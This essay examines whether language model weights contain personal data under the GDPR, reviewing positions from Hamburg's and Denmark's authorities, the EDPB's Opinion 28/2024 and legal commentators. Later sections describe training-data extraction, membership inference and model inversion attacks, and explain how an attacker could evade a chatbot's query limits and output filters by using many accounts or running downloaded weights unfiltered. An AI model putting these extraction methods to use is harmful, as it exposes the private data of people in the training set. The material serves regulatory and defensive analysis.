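# Do Model Weights Contain the Data They Were Trained On? The Legal and Technical Evidence

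## What is stored in a model's weights, and why does the law care?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers make one by running an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the web, through a training procedure that produces a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The text includes news stories, forum posts and staff pages, which contain facts about many people. Data protection authorities, courts and computer scientists disagree about whether the file still contains those facts. This matters in the European Union because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers the file only if it contains personal data.

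### From a sentence to a file of numbers

One short German sentence illustrates the process: *Mia Müller hat gelogen* ("Mia Müller has lied"). Mia Müller is a fictional person from *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI). Suppose that she were real and that a developer had collected the sentence from a public web page.

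Before a model can process the sentence, a program cuts it into tokens, pieces that are usually shorter than a word and longer than a letter. A typical tokenizer cuts this sentence into eight: M, ia, Mü, ller, hat, gel, ogen and the full stop. Each token has a fixed number. In OpenAI's GPT-3 tokenizer, which HmbBfDI used, "I" is 40 and "st" is 301. A tokenizer usually has tens of thousands of tokens and uses the same set for every text. The "ogen" that ends *gelogen* also ends *personenbezogen* ("relating to a person"), and "gel" followed by "b" makes *gelb* ("yellow").

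The model replaces each code number with a row of decimals (−0.74, 0.42, −0.53 and so on) and passes these rows through many layers of multiplication and addition. It then estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic. Llama 3, which Meta released for download, comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

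Training sets the values of the model's parameters. IWGDPT's *Working Paper on Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), by an international group of data protection authorities and experts, describes a loop of four steps. The algorithm picks a stretch of training text, feeds in all of it except the end, measures how far the model's prediction was from what came next, and then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. For Mia's sentence, the input might end at "gel", and the right answer would be "ogen". Nobody has to label the right answer, because the text already contains it. Developers usually measure the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. If "ogen" got 2 percent, the error is about 3.9. If repeated training raises that to 90 percent, the error falls to about 0.1.

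The model uses the same weights to predict every other text in the collection, so the adjustments for Mia's sentence are combined with adjustments for recipes, football results and other people called Müller. The finished file contains long tables of decimals. A search for "Müller" finds nothing, and no row or block is set aside for Mia. (A separate vocabulary list pairs fragments such as "Mü" and "ller" with code numbers, but it would look the same if Mia had never appeared in the training text.) The file is also too small to hold a complete copy of all the training text. The Pile, a well-known training collection, is 825 gigabytes, while 8 billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 16 gigabytes.

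The model may still complete the sentence. To generate text, the software gives the model a prompt, gets a probability for each possible next token, draws one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this sampling. Users can often change how random the draw is, and at the lowest setting the software always picks the most likely token.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that after "Mia Müller hat" the model gives "gel" a probability of 0.5, then "ogen" 0.8, then the full stop 0.9. The product is a 36 percent chance of the exact sentence, and a user who tries ten times has about a 99 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A model that was not trained on the sentence might give 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, or one chance in 2,000. The chance is not zero because *gelogen* is an ordinary German word that a model can put after anybody's name.

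Real models do this with much longer passages. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reproduces an exhibit from the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted with text from a *Times* investigation of the city's taxi trade, continued with long stretches of the article, nearly word for word.

### Where an answer can come from

The difference between a model, such as GPT-4, and a system, such as ChatGPT, is important in this dispute. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint board of the EU's national data protection authorities, uses this distinction throughout its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Training produces a model, which becomes a system only when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. A commercial chatbot usually also has filters on its inputs and outputs,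 and often a connection to a search engine.

If the words "Mia Müller has lied" appear in a chatbot's answer, they could have come from three places. Training may have left them in the weights. The user may have put them in the prompt, for example by pasting in an email and asking for a summary. Or the system may have fetched them from the web or a connected database while the user waited. The software then adds the fetched text to the prompt before the model runs, so the model receives a fetched page the same way it receives a pasted email.

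Text looks the same on the screen whether it came from the model's weights, a search or database, or the conversation itself. To test the weights alone, an investigator has to switch off search and databases, start with an empty conversation and keep the answer out of the question. The remedy also depends on the source. If the owner of a web page deletes it, the search result will disappear, but the weights won't change.

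A chatbot's failure to produce a text is just as hard to interpret. Developers can make a system refuse certain prompts, or check its outputs against a list before they reach the user, but as Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, neither measure changes the model. Further training can also change how a model responds. After the first round of training, a model is only a "document completer", a phrase IWGDPT borrows from an AI practitioner. When OpenAI's staff asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests. InstructGPT, the same model after further training on how to respond to instructions, gave an explanation. So even if a chatbot will not finish Mia's sentence, a different prompt might still produce it from the same weights.

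### The GDPR's terms

Article 4(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Someone is identifiable if others can pick them out, directly or indirectly, for example by a name, an identification number or location data. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, note that the EU's Court of Justice applies the definition to opinions as well as facts, and that personal data keeps its legal status after publication. Being false and freely available online would therefore not disqualify the sentence about Mia. It is less clear whether the sentence identifies anyone, because Müller is a common name in Germany and it may take a town or an employer to show which Mia is meant.

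The Regulation does not cover anonymous information. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Regulation, whether information is anonymous depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used", by the controller or by anyone else, to identify the person. According to the text reproduced by activemind.legal, an assessor must weigh all objective factors, including the cost of identification, the time it takes, the technology available at the time and how that technology is developing. HmbBfDI gives the example of a library card that shows only a number, which is personal data for someone with access to the library's database. By the same logic, anonymous information can become personal data as tools get cheaper, even if the information itself doesn't change.

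This definition looks fairly stable. The EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In October 2026, the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing wording, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

A controller is the person or organization that determines why and how to process personal data, and it has most of the duties under the law. Processing means almost anything one can do with data, and Article 4(2) expressly lists storage. That explains much of why the debate is so heated, because if the weights contain personal data, a company that downloads a model and leaves it untouched on a server is already processing. Nolte and colleagues draw this conclusion. HmbBfDI starts from the premise that a language model stores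 no personal data, and concludes that merely keeping one is not processing.

### Four meanings of "contain"

The disagreement is partly about facts and law and partly about what "contain" means. People who ask whether the weights contain Mia's sentence can mean at least four different things.

In the plainest sense, weights would contain training data if they held a *readable copy*, meaning text stored at some location in the file, as in a document or database record. Nobody in this debate seriously claims that they do. Even the EDPB accepts that models do not usually hold records that anyone could isolate.

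A *recoverable encoding* holds information in a changed form from which some procedure can get it back. A JPEG file, for example, looks like gibberish in a text editor, but as Nolte and colleagues observe, it can still be personal data. Model weights are only partly comparable, because a JPEG viewer returns the whole picture every time. HmbBfDI correctly draws a similar contrast with encryption, where the right key restores the full original, whereas no key turns a set of weights back into all the training data. This does not settle the matter for Mia, because someone may still be able to recover particular sentences. By Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece.

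A model can also have a *disposition to produce the information*. This is a claim about behavior: some prompt will bring out the sentence with some probability. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) bases its copyright analysis on the difference between this disposition and an encoding. A model might contain a copy of a work, or it might hold only information from which it can assemble one in response to particular prompts.

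A model's disposition to produce a text does not by itself show that its weights contain the text, since any chatbot will repeat the sentence about Mia if a user types it in and asks for it back. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *Times*'s lawsuit on this ground, writing that one can also find the day's lead article in a toothpick, given a precise enough way to measure the toothpick and translate the result. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model, unlike a toothpick, is not neutral between texts, because training makes it much better at generating some than others.

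The strength of a matching output as evidence therefore depends on how much of the information the prompt already supplied. If a short prompt produces a long matching passage, the match is unlikely to be luck. Even with a 50% chance of getting each token right, a model would get 100 in a row right only about once in a million trillion trillion attempts. Most facts about people are far shorter than newspaper articles. Mia's sentence needs only three tokens after the prompt, and a model could supply those from a general knowledge of German. An output that matches the training text is therefore often weaker evidence for personal data than for a copyrighted book, and researchers need other methods to tell retention from a good guess.

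The weakest meaning is a *statistical trace*, where the sentence had some effect on the weights but nobody can recover it from them. For example, if Mia is 1.60 meters tall and belongs to a group of 1,000 people whose average height is 1.70 meters, removing her changes the average by a tenth of a millimeter. Nobody could work out her height from the average alone, but anyone who knew both averages and the size of the group could calculate it exactly. Researchers can sometimes use a trace to estimate whether a given record was in a model's training data, which they call membership inference. HmbBfDI regards this as evidence of what data the developer used, but not as evidence that the model stores it. For some models, the fact that a record was in the training data is itself sensitive, for instance if every record came from patients with the same disease.

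Some of the public statements are compatible once these meanings are separated. HmbBfDI writes that the text "Mia Müller" is not stored anywhere within the model, which is true if "stored" means kept as a readable copy. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), warns that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. This is a disposition, and if the passage is long or specific enough, it is also good evidence of an encoding. The EDPB describes training data as "absorbed" in the parameters, where it may keep its original information in mathematical form, and makes the legal answer depend on whether someone could obtain that information with means reasonably likely to be used. Lemley and Cooper expect a similar rule in American copyright law, under which a model contains a copy only if it is straightforward to extract one.

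### What hangs on the answer

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model's weights contain personal data, a question on which national authorities had no common position. If they do, everyone who holds the file needs a legal basis for holding it, including companies that had no part in the training and cannot see what the file contains. A person could ask any of these holders what the model contains about her, or demand that they correct or erase it, and a developer's unlawful training might affect whether others can lawfully use the model. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the file. Her rights then apply to the text that the developer collected, and to the prompts and outputs of the systems that run on the model. The EDPB also accepts that unlawful training should not then affect the lawfulness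 of the model's later use, although the GDPR still applies to any personal data that a company collects and processes while running the model.

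## Why did some authorities say that language models hold no personal data?

Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, gave one of the first official answers in October 2023, in guidance for public bodies planning to use AI. It compared a trained model with a statistical report. A report that gives only conclusions and totals is not personal data, even though statisticians produced it from records about individuals. Datatilsynet's starting point was that the same is true of AI models. It knew that attackers can sometimes work out from a model whose data went into its training, but it did not think this risk made the model itself personal data.

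In January 2024, Datatilsynet applied this view to a real model. Kammeradvokaten's *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025), a memo by the Danish government's lawyers, describes the case. A group of municipalities had developed language models to find names, identity numbers and other details that staff might have to withhold when answering requests for access to public files. Their dataset came from municipal websites and included names, addresses and phone numbers of employees and local politicians. One of the municipalities, Sønderborg, wanted to publish the base model. Datatilsynet replied that data protection law did not, in principle, apply to publishing it, because such a system holds only the logic of the patterns it has learned to recognize. It added that Sønderborg should secure the model or take it offline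 if it learned of attacks.

This reasoning suits software that marks names in documents much better than it suits a chatbot. Nolte and colleagues object that a user can give a language model someone's name and get personal data back, which nobody can do with a statistical report. The comparison also assumes that training has thoroughly mixed everyone's data. A statistical table can still reveal personal data if one of its cells covers a single person.

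HmbBfDI went further in July 2024, with a technical and legal argument about language models in particular. It concluded that storing a model is not processing, that people can demand access, correction or deletion only for the inputs and outputs of the system around the model, and that others can lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it. All three conclusions depend on the claim that the model holds no personal data. HmbBfDI mainly argued that nothing in the weights relates to a person. Its fallback argument was that getting training data out of a model takes too much effort, or may be illegal.

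### Tokens and the people they describe

The main argument starts with how a model splits a name such as Mia Müller into fragments: "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these contains information about anyone. The model also learns how fragments go together. For example, "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, "effort"). Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) regards this as a fact about German, not about Mia Müller.

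HmbBfDI then compares the contents of a model with things that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data. An IP address connects online activity to a person, an exam script shows what a candidate knows, and a vehicle identification number can lead to the car's owner. HmbBfDI finds no such "targeted association" in a model's tokens, or in its embeddings, the rows of decimals that represent them. It concludes that the stored information does not "relate to" anyone. On this view, the means anyone has of identifying people are irrelevant, because the model contains nothing to identify them from.

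HmbBfDI is right about single tokens, but by the same argument, an ordinary text file would hold no personal data. Individually, the letters M, i and a carry no information about Mia, and neither do the ones and zeros that encode them. Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm, two lawyers writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, point out that the joint working party of the EU's data protection authorities addressed this in 2007. It said that information can be personal data in any technical format, including binary code in a computer's memory. The information is in the combination of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about six billion billion different sequences of four, so four common tokens can easily make up a rare name.

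The weights also connect words that are much further apart than "Mü" and "ller". In VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), the Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal objects that HmbBfDI considers the embeddings and ignores the rest of the network, including the attention mechanism, which lets a model take earlier words into account when it predicts the next one. After "Donald Trump was born on", for example, the right continuation depends on who Donald Trump is. When Rosenthal asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the date directly, rather than through ChatGPT, it reliably answered 14 June 1946, even when he varied the wording and the randomness setting. The date was not in the prompt, so it must have come from the model. One such example is enough to refute the claim that language models hold no personal data at all. We can infer little about Mia from it, since few people appear in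 as much text as Trump.

Nolte and colleagues tried changing such a fact inside GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model originally completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". After they altered some of its weights with a published editing method, it answered "Macron". Its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower didn't change, but it also still answered "Trump" to a differently worded question about the American president. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the model stores personal data and that people can edit it. The result suggests that the weights held an association that a fairly narrow edit could change. This counts against HmbBfDI's statement that nobody can adjust particular parameters without putting the whole model at risk, which it supports by citing an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot kept talking about the Golden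 Gate Bridge. But the edit changed the answer to only one of the two wordings, so it doesn't show that anyone could find and delete everything a model holds about a person.

### Encryption is only one way to store something

HmbBfDI's contrast between weights and an encrypted file is sound, but it rules out only one kind of storage. The GDPR covers "any information" about a person, so losing most of the other information is no defense. A photocopy of a staff directory with only one legible line still contains that line.

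GPT-3, at 350 gigabytes, is about 128 times smaller than its training data, according to VISCHER, which infers that a model keeps mostly information that recurs often or is unusually specific. But an average ratio doesn't show whether a model kept any particular fact. A name and a date of birth fit into about 50 bytes. At 50 bytes each, 70 million such facts could fit into one percent of a model the size of GPT-3. Nobody knows how models divide up their capacity, so this calculation shows only that file size is not enough to determine whether a model holds personal data.

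Everyday formats such as JPEG also lose information, but a face in a JPEG photograph usually remains recognizable. Nolte and colleagues add that a blurred picture or a partly wrong description may be enough to identify someone. Their comparison of training to zipping a file is less helpful, because unzipping restores every byte.

HmbBfDI also argues that a model creates its output afresh each time rather than looking it up as a database would. VISCHER replies with the example of a graph database, which stores separate items and the links between them and combines them into an answer that nobody entered in that form. The fact that a model's output depends on probabilities and may be wrong does not support HmbBfDI's position either. Moerel and Storm note for IAPP that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and that rule would have no purpose if inaccurate information could not be personal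 data.

### How much effort is too much?

The fallback argument rests on *Breyer*, the Court of Justice's 2016 judgment on IP addresses. HmbBfDI reads it as excluding any means of identification that the law prohibits or that would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor. It argues that extracting training data from a model could be excluded on both grounds. An attacker needs expertise that ordinary users lack. The attacker also has to compare the output with the original training text to tell real data from invented text, and developers rarely publish that text in full. One research team reported spending only $200, but HmbBfDI objects that this covered 25 million queries, not the researchers' time and skill or the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text. Developers also tend to block an attack once they know of it, and someone who deliberately gets around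 their protections might be committing a crime in Germany.

The objection about the $200 is fair. The point about checking is weaker, because someone can get information without proving where it came from. Someone who extracts Mia's phone number can check it by calling her. The developer already has the training text, and Recital 26 counts the means available to the controller as well as to outsiders. On criminal law, HmbBfDI says only that an offense "cannot be ruled out". It is hard to see what protection someone would get around by prompting a model they had lawfully downloaded to their own computer. Some personal data, such as Trump's date of birth, can be obtained without any attack.

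Both authorities also gave advice that fits poorly with their position. HmbBfDI tells organizations that run a language model on their own servers to prevent extraction by using the developer's safeguards and adding their own filters, though in a footnote it doubts that the extractable records are personal data. Datatilsynet warned that a successful attack might be a personal data breach. In their IAPP article, Moerel and Storm object that this kind of reasoning reverses the GDPR's logic, because the law requires security on the grounds that personal data could leak, and it still applies when the security works. Their objection goes slightly too far, since the effort needed to identify someone is a proper part of the legal test, and good protection increases that effort. But the effort varies between models and changes as techniques improve, so it cannot support a conclusion about every language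 model.

### The prompt as a key

VISCHER agrees with HmbBfDI's critics that weights can contain personal data, but argues that they do not contain it for everyone. Rosenthal reads EU and Swiss case law to mean that the same information can be personal data for one party and not for another, depending on who can identify the person. A guard who has no key to a vault of personal files does not have the personal data inside. With a language model, the prompt works as the key, since it can supply a person's name and the model then supplies the rest. This view does not require a key that restores the entire training set, because a prompt retrieves one item at a time.

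Rosenthal turns the idea into a test. The first step is to identify who writes the prompts and reads the answers. The second is to judge whether those people are reasonably likely to enter a prompt that produces information about someone they can identify, considering both what they want from the model and what they could type. The last is to vary the wording and the randomness setting. If the answer stays the same, the model probably holds an association with that person, and if it changes, the model probably lacks that information and is generating something plausible.

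Rosenthal asked GPT-4o in German for the birthday of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. It gave 9, 14 or 3 October 1987, depending on the randomness setting. When he asked for the "date of birth" instead, it gave 11 October. With the full name "Maximilian Schrems", the 11th became a fairly likely answer. Rosenthal infers that the model contained the month and year but not the day, at least when he used the short name. He leaves open whether any of the dates was right. In his view, the output was personal data each time, even where the model did not contain the day.

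This is a more useful test than checking whether "Mia Müller" appears in the file, but a consistent answer can have other causes. A model might output every time that Mia Müller speaks German simply because of her name.

The part of the test that deals with people's interests is harder to accept, because Recital 26 does not limit the inquiry to what the holder of the information wants to do. Under this part, a company that uses a model only to summarize its own documents need not treat the model as containing personal data. The provider of a public chatbot could also argue that it need only expect questions about public figures until it receives prompts about other people, even though people have obvious reasons to ask about neighbors, job applicants and former partners.

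Kammeradvokaten reached a different result, although the facts suited Rosenthal's approach. Danish government agencies wanted to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, to draft documents, answer staff questions and prepare letters to citizens, not to look people up. Kammeradvokaten concluded that courts would most likely find personal data in the models behind Copilot, including GPT-4.5, and that the agencies process that data by using the product. In its view, it is enough that someone can, with reasonable means, get the model to reconstruct personal data with high probability.

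### Is "storage" the wrong question?

Moerel and Storm concede in their IAPP article that language models do not "store" personal data in a technical sense, but they argue that the legal question doesn't depend on storage in that sense. Under the working party's 2007 opinion, information can relate to a person through its content, the purpose of using it, or the result of using it, and any one is enough. HmbBfDI looked only at content. A chatbot that answers questions about named people can affect them, so on this argument the information in the model relates to them through purpose and result. The Court of Justice used the same three alternatives in *Nowak*, the exam-script case that HmbBfDI itself cites.

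These authorities compare chatbots with search engines. In *GC and Others*, the Court held a search engine responsible because showing links in response to someone's name can seriously affect that person's privacy. It did not ask whether the engine stored the data. The comparison works well for deciding who is responsible for a chatbot's output. It is less helpful for deciding whether a model stores personal data, because the Court had already found in *Google Spain* that a search engine records personal data in its index and keeps it on its servers.

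The argument could also apply to programs that hold no personal data. VISCHER describes a simple program that combines random names with random birthdays. Its output would be personal data if readers took it to be about a real person, yet the program contains no information about anyone. The search-engine cases also give little guidance on whether a company is processing personal data if it downloads a model and never runs it, because there are no outputs to affect anybody.

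Moerel and Storm's strongest practical point is that when a company rents access to someone else's model, often only the model's provider can retrain it or block a false answer about a person. A right that applies only against the renting company may therefore achieve little. They overstate the problem when they say that providers would escape all responsibility for inaccurate outputs. HmbBfDI allows claims about outputs against whichever provider or deployer is responsible for the system, which would cover OpenAI when it runs ChatGPT itself.

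### What is left of Hamburg's case?

HmbBfDI's critics accept parts of its argument. VISCHER agrees that a model loses most of the personal details in its training data, and thinks that in many uses, perhaps most, the model contains no personal data. Moerel and Storm agree that a model is not a database. HmbBfDI is also right that one plausible output may match the training text by coincidence. If Mia appeared once, on one web page, then "the model does not contain her data" could easily be correct. But that conclusion would apply only to that model and the sentence about her, and it would need evidence.

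HmbBfDI's conclusion about unlawful training matches the EDPB's if a model really is anonymous, but it fails as a general rule because not every model is. VISCHER holds that a developer's breach does not make later use of the model unlawful, unless the user is still processing the personal data concerned. Moerel and Storm doubt that anyone could use an unlawfully trained model consistently with the GDPR's duties of fairness and accountability.

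The authorities' joint bodies soon departed from the general claim that language models hold no personal data. According to IAPP, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities said in September 2024 that in the vast majority of cases one cannot rule out that language models involve processing personal data. That December, the EDPB rejected what a commentary on LexBlog calls the "Hamburg thesis" and called for case-by-case assessment.

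Neither HmbBfDI nor Datatilsynet seems to have withdrawn its statement by October 2025, when a memo by Kammeradvokaten, the Danish government's lawyers, still presented HmbBfDI's 2024 paper and Datatilsynet's 2023 guidance as the authorities' views. Kammeradvokaten accepts Datatilsynet's comparison with a statistical report as a starting point for AI models in general, but thinks it needs qualifying for large language models because their weights are known to reproduce personal data. This opinion does not change Datatilsynet's position.

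## When does the EDPB treat a model as anonymous?

The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many of the largest technology companies. The request followed proceedings in which X agreed to suspend its use of some personal data for its chatbot Grok, according to Lewis Silkin's *DPC casts gimlet eye on AI* (2024). In its *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board* (2024), the DPC also cited complaints from across Europe.

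Its first question was whether a model trained on personal data falls outside the legal definition of personal data "in all cases". The EDPB answered no, which means that at least one model can hold personal data, not that all or most do. It told authorities to assess each model separately and gave them a test.

An opinion of this kind does not bind developers, but the EDPB expects national authorities to take "utmost account" of it when they investigate. If an authority doesn't follow it, any other authority or the European Commission can start a dispute procedure, according to the EDPB's *In which cases is the dispute resolution mechanism of Art. 65.1 (c)*. That procedure ends in a binding decision.

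Whether a company can challenge an EDPB document in court depends partly on whether the document is binding. In April 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to another EDPB opinion, on services that make users accept tracking or pay. It held that the opinion "does not produce binding legal effects vis-à-vis third parties", as MLex's *Meta's appeal against EU privacy watchdogs' 'consent or pay' opinion rejected* (2025) reports. Meta appealed that July, according to LexisNexis' *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order* (2025). By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) ruled in a case brought by WhatsApp that a company can challenge a binding EDPB decision that directly concerns it. On the General Court's reasoning, a developer that disagrees with Opinion 28/2024 has to wait until an authority applies it before going to court. A commentary on Meta's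 case, *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, identifies this as the central problem, because EDPB guidance can influence companies even where it stretches the law.

### From "absorbed" data to a two-part test

The EDPB first considers a model's purpose. Many models trained on personal data are meant to draw conclusions about other people. For example, a bank might train a model on data about past borrowers and use it to assess new applicants. Such a model could be anonymous, even though its predictions about the applicants are personal data.

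Other models are designed to provide information about the people in their training data, and the EDPB says that these cannot be anonymous. Its examples are a model fine-tuned (trained further) on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it, and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training.

The second example might cover many models. Chatbots answer questions about Donald Trump, and their developers presumably want the answers to be right. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and two colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird warn that the Opinion causes problems for models that return information about public figures. A developer could argue that it designed its chatbot to write about anything, and that facts about people are a by-product. The EDPB does not say whether the second example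 covers such a chatbot. This may not matter much in practice, because a chatbot that reliably gives Trump's date of birth would probably also fail the test for other models.

That test applies to models not designed to give out training data. The EDPB reasons that personal data may still be "absorbed" in their parameters. It adds that information can relate to a person even if its technical format hides the connection, as long as software can recover that connection, which answers HmbBfDI's argument about tokens.

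For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface
- the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The words "whether or not they meant to" cover ordinary users as well as attackers. If someone asks a chatbot for the number of a plumber called Müller and gets Mia's private number from the training data, they have obtained personal data by accident.

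Both likelihoods must be insignificant for any data subject, so a model that protects almost everyone still fails. This requirement also makes anonymity harder to achieve for organizations that build on someone else's model. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) applies the Opinion to a language model fine-tuned on medical records and concludes that the result is not anonymous, even if no health data leaks, because the underlying model may still reproduce personal data from its original training. On this reading, a hospital cannot make such a model anonymous just by protecting its own patients' records.

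The word "insignificant" comes from *Breyer*, the judgment on which HmbBfDI based its fallback argument. In the passage SCL reproduces, the Court of Justice asked whether the risk of identification "appears in reality to be insignificant". Besides cost and technology, the EDPB tells authorities to consider the training data and method, who can get access to the model, and what else those people know. Authorities also have to consider the controller, other users, and outsiders who get hold of the model without permission.

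### What a developer can show

The developer must show that its model is anonymous. If an authority reviews the developer's documentation and cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule without first extracting anyone's data. Such a finding would rest on missing proof and would not establish that the weights contain anyone's data. The EDPB lists the kinds of evidence that authorities may examine, and warns that the presence or absence of any one item is not conclusive.

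Some of the evidence concerns the *choice and preparation of training data*. Authorities can ask which sources the developer excluded, how it filtered out personal details, and whether it considered using anonymous data or pseudonymized data, in which codes typically replace names. This can be strong evidence, because a model cannot memorize a page it was never trained on. But the same details may appear on another page, and filters are imperfect. A filter that catches 99.9 percent of phone numbers would still let through 100,000 out of 100 million.

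Removing names may not be enough either. In *OC v Commission*, which the EDPB cites, the EU's anti-fraud office had published a press release about an unnamed Greek scientist. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024), the release mentioned a grant of about €1.1 million and a father employed at the same university, and a German journalist worked out who she was. The General Court had held that she was not identifiable, but eucrim's *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* reports that the Court of Justice found this to be an error of law.

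*Training methods* are the next kind of evidence. Regularization, a group of techniques that discourage a model from fitting individual examples too closely, usually reduces memorization. But its use is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized a particular person's data, because a model can generalize well on average and still retain an unusual record.

Differential privacy is more informative. It adds random noise during training to limit how much one person's data can affect the result. In its simplest form, a number called epsilon sets the limit. Including someone's data can make any given result at most *e*^epsilon times as likely. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Mia's data was in the training set. If epsilon is 0.1, nothing the outsider does with the model can justify raising that estimate above about 52.5 percent. If epsilon is 8, the ceiling is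 99.97 percent, which is almost no guarantee.

Protection also depends on what the guarantee covers. If it covers one web page at a time and Mia appears on five, she is less protected than the stated figure suggests. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, note that a strict limit often makes large models too imprecise, so developers choose a looser one. They know of no data protection authority that has said what values are acceptable.

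*Output measures*, such as training a model to refuse requests for phone numbers, can make users less likely to get personal data through queries. The EDPB recognizes that these measures may do nothing to prevent direct extraction, so they are evidence for only one half of the test.

The EDPB also wants authorities to look at *tests against known attacks*, and names several. Membership inference tries to tell whether a record was in the training data, but HmbBfDI does not accept it as evidence of what a model stores. Attribute inference tries to fill in a missing fact about someone. Regurgitation tests look for training data in the model's outputs. Model inversion works backward from a model's responses to the data behind them, for example from a face-recognition model to a picture of someone's face. Reconstruction attacks try to rebuild training records. The list also includes exfiltration,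 which the EDPB does not define but which generally means getting data out without permission.

A successful attack is direct evidence against anonymity, unless the result came from luck or a biased test. The EDPB accepts that a failed attack can be evidence only that the model resists that attack, and even this depends on how sensitive the test was. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a membership test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If a tester runs it on 1,000 training records and the model reveals nothing, the test will still flag about one by chance, and it will flag three or more about 8 percent of the time. A tester who saw three flags could therefore easily dismiss them as noise, even if the model had exposed two of those people.

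Finally, authorities can examine *audits and documentation*, including code reviews, risk assessments, advice from the company's data protection officer, the ratio of training data to parameters, and reports on who tested the model, when and how. An authority can use these records to check whether the developer built the model as planned and whether the tests were good, but the records do not measure what the weights retain.

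### The same weights, downloaded and behind a filter

Suppose that a developer's training data included Mia's nine-digit phone number, and that the prompt "Mia Müller's phone number is" produces it once in 10,000 attempts. (These figures are made up.) Picking digits at random would produce it only once in a billion attempts.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can run the prompt 50,000 times. They have a 99 percent chance of seeing the number at least once, and would see it about five times on average. If the model's invented numbers rarely repeat, Mia's will stand out. They could also skip the sampling and read the model's probabilities directly. An output filter supplied with the model will not prevent this, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. This likelihood is hard to call insignificant, so the model is not anonymous.

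Now suppose the developer keeps the same weights on its own servers and sells access to a chatbot. Each account gets 100 prompts a day, and a filter blocks 99 out of every 100 phone numbers. A customer who uses a day's prompts to look for Mia's number has about a one in 10,000 chance of seeing it. An authority might well consider that insignificant for an ordinary customer. But as Brännvall and colleagues point out, an attacker can get around such limits by spreading queries over many accounts. With 1,000 accounts, the chance in one day rises to almost 10 percent. An authority would have to ask how easily the developer could detect and stop this.

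Even if the service passes for every customer, the developer still has the weights. The EDPB says the assessment should consider direct access to the model, the controller's own means, and unintended disclosure. One of the developer's engineers, or a thief who copied the file, could run the 50,000 prompts without the filter. The developer would need to show that such access is unlikely to be used this way, for example because few employees have it and the company logs what they do. The EDPB accepts that the assessment may differ between a public model and one available only to employees, and it treats restricted access and legal safeguards as relevant.

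So the model behind the service could count as anonymous even if the downloadable one does not, but the filter alone would not be enough. The Opinion does not settle how to treat a developer that could easily extract the data but has no wish to. Rosenthal's approach for VISCHER would give weight to that lack of interest. The EDPB asks what means are reasonably likely to be used, but does not say how much motives count.

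Access also affects what a developer can do if someone publishes a better attack. The operator of a service can tighten its limits or withdraw the model, although it cannot take back answers it has already given. A developer that has released the weights cannot recall downloaded copies. Brännvall and colleagues therefore suggest testing models with downloadable weights against stronger attackers than the developer expects, but note that even this may not cover a new kind of attack.

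### Is the standard too vague, or too strict?

The Opinion sets no numerical threshold, and its wording of the standard varies. In one paragraph, authorities need evidence that personal data "cannot" be extracted with reasonable means, while in another the likelihood must be "insignificant". The EDPB wrote "very unlikely" in its press release. It explains that it gave general guidance because AI models vary widely and change quickly.

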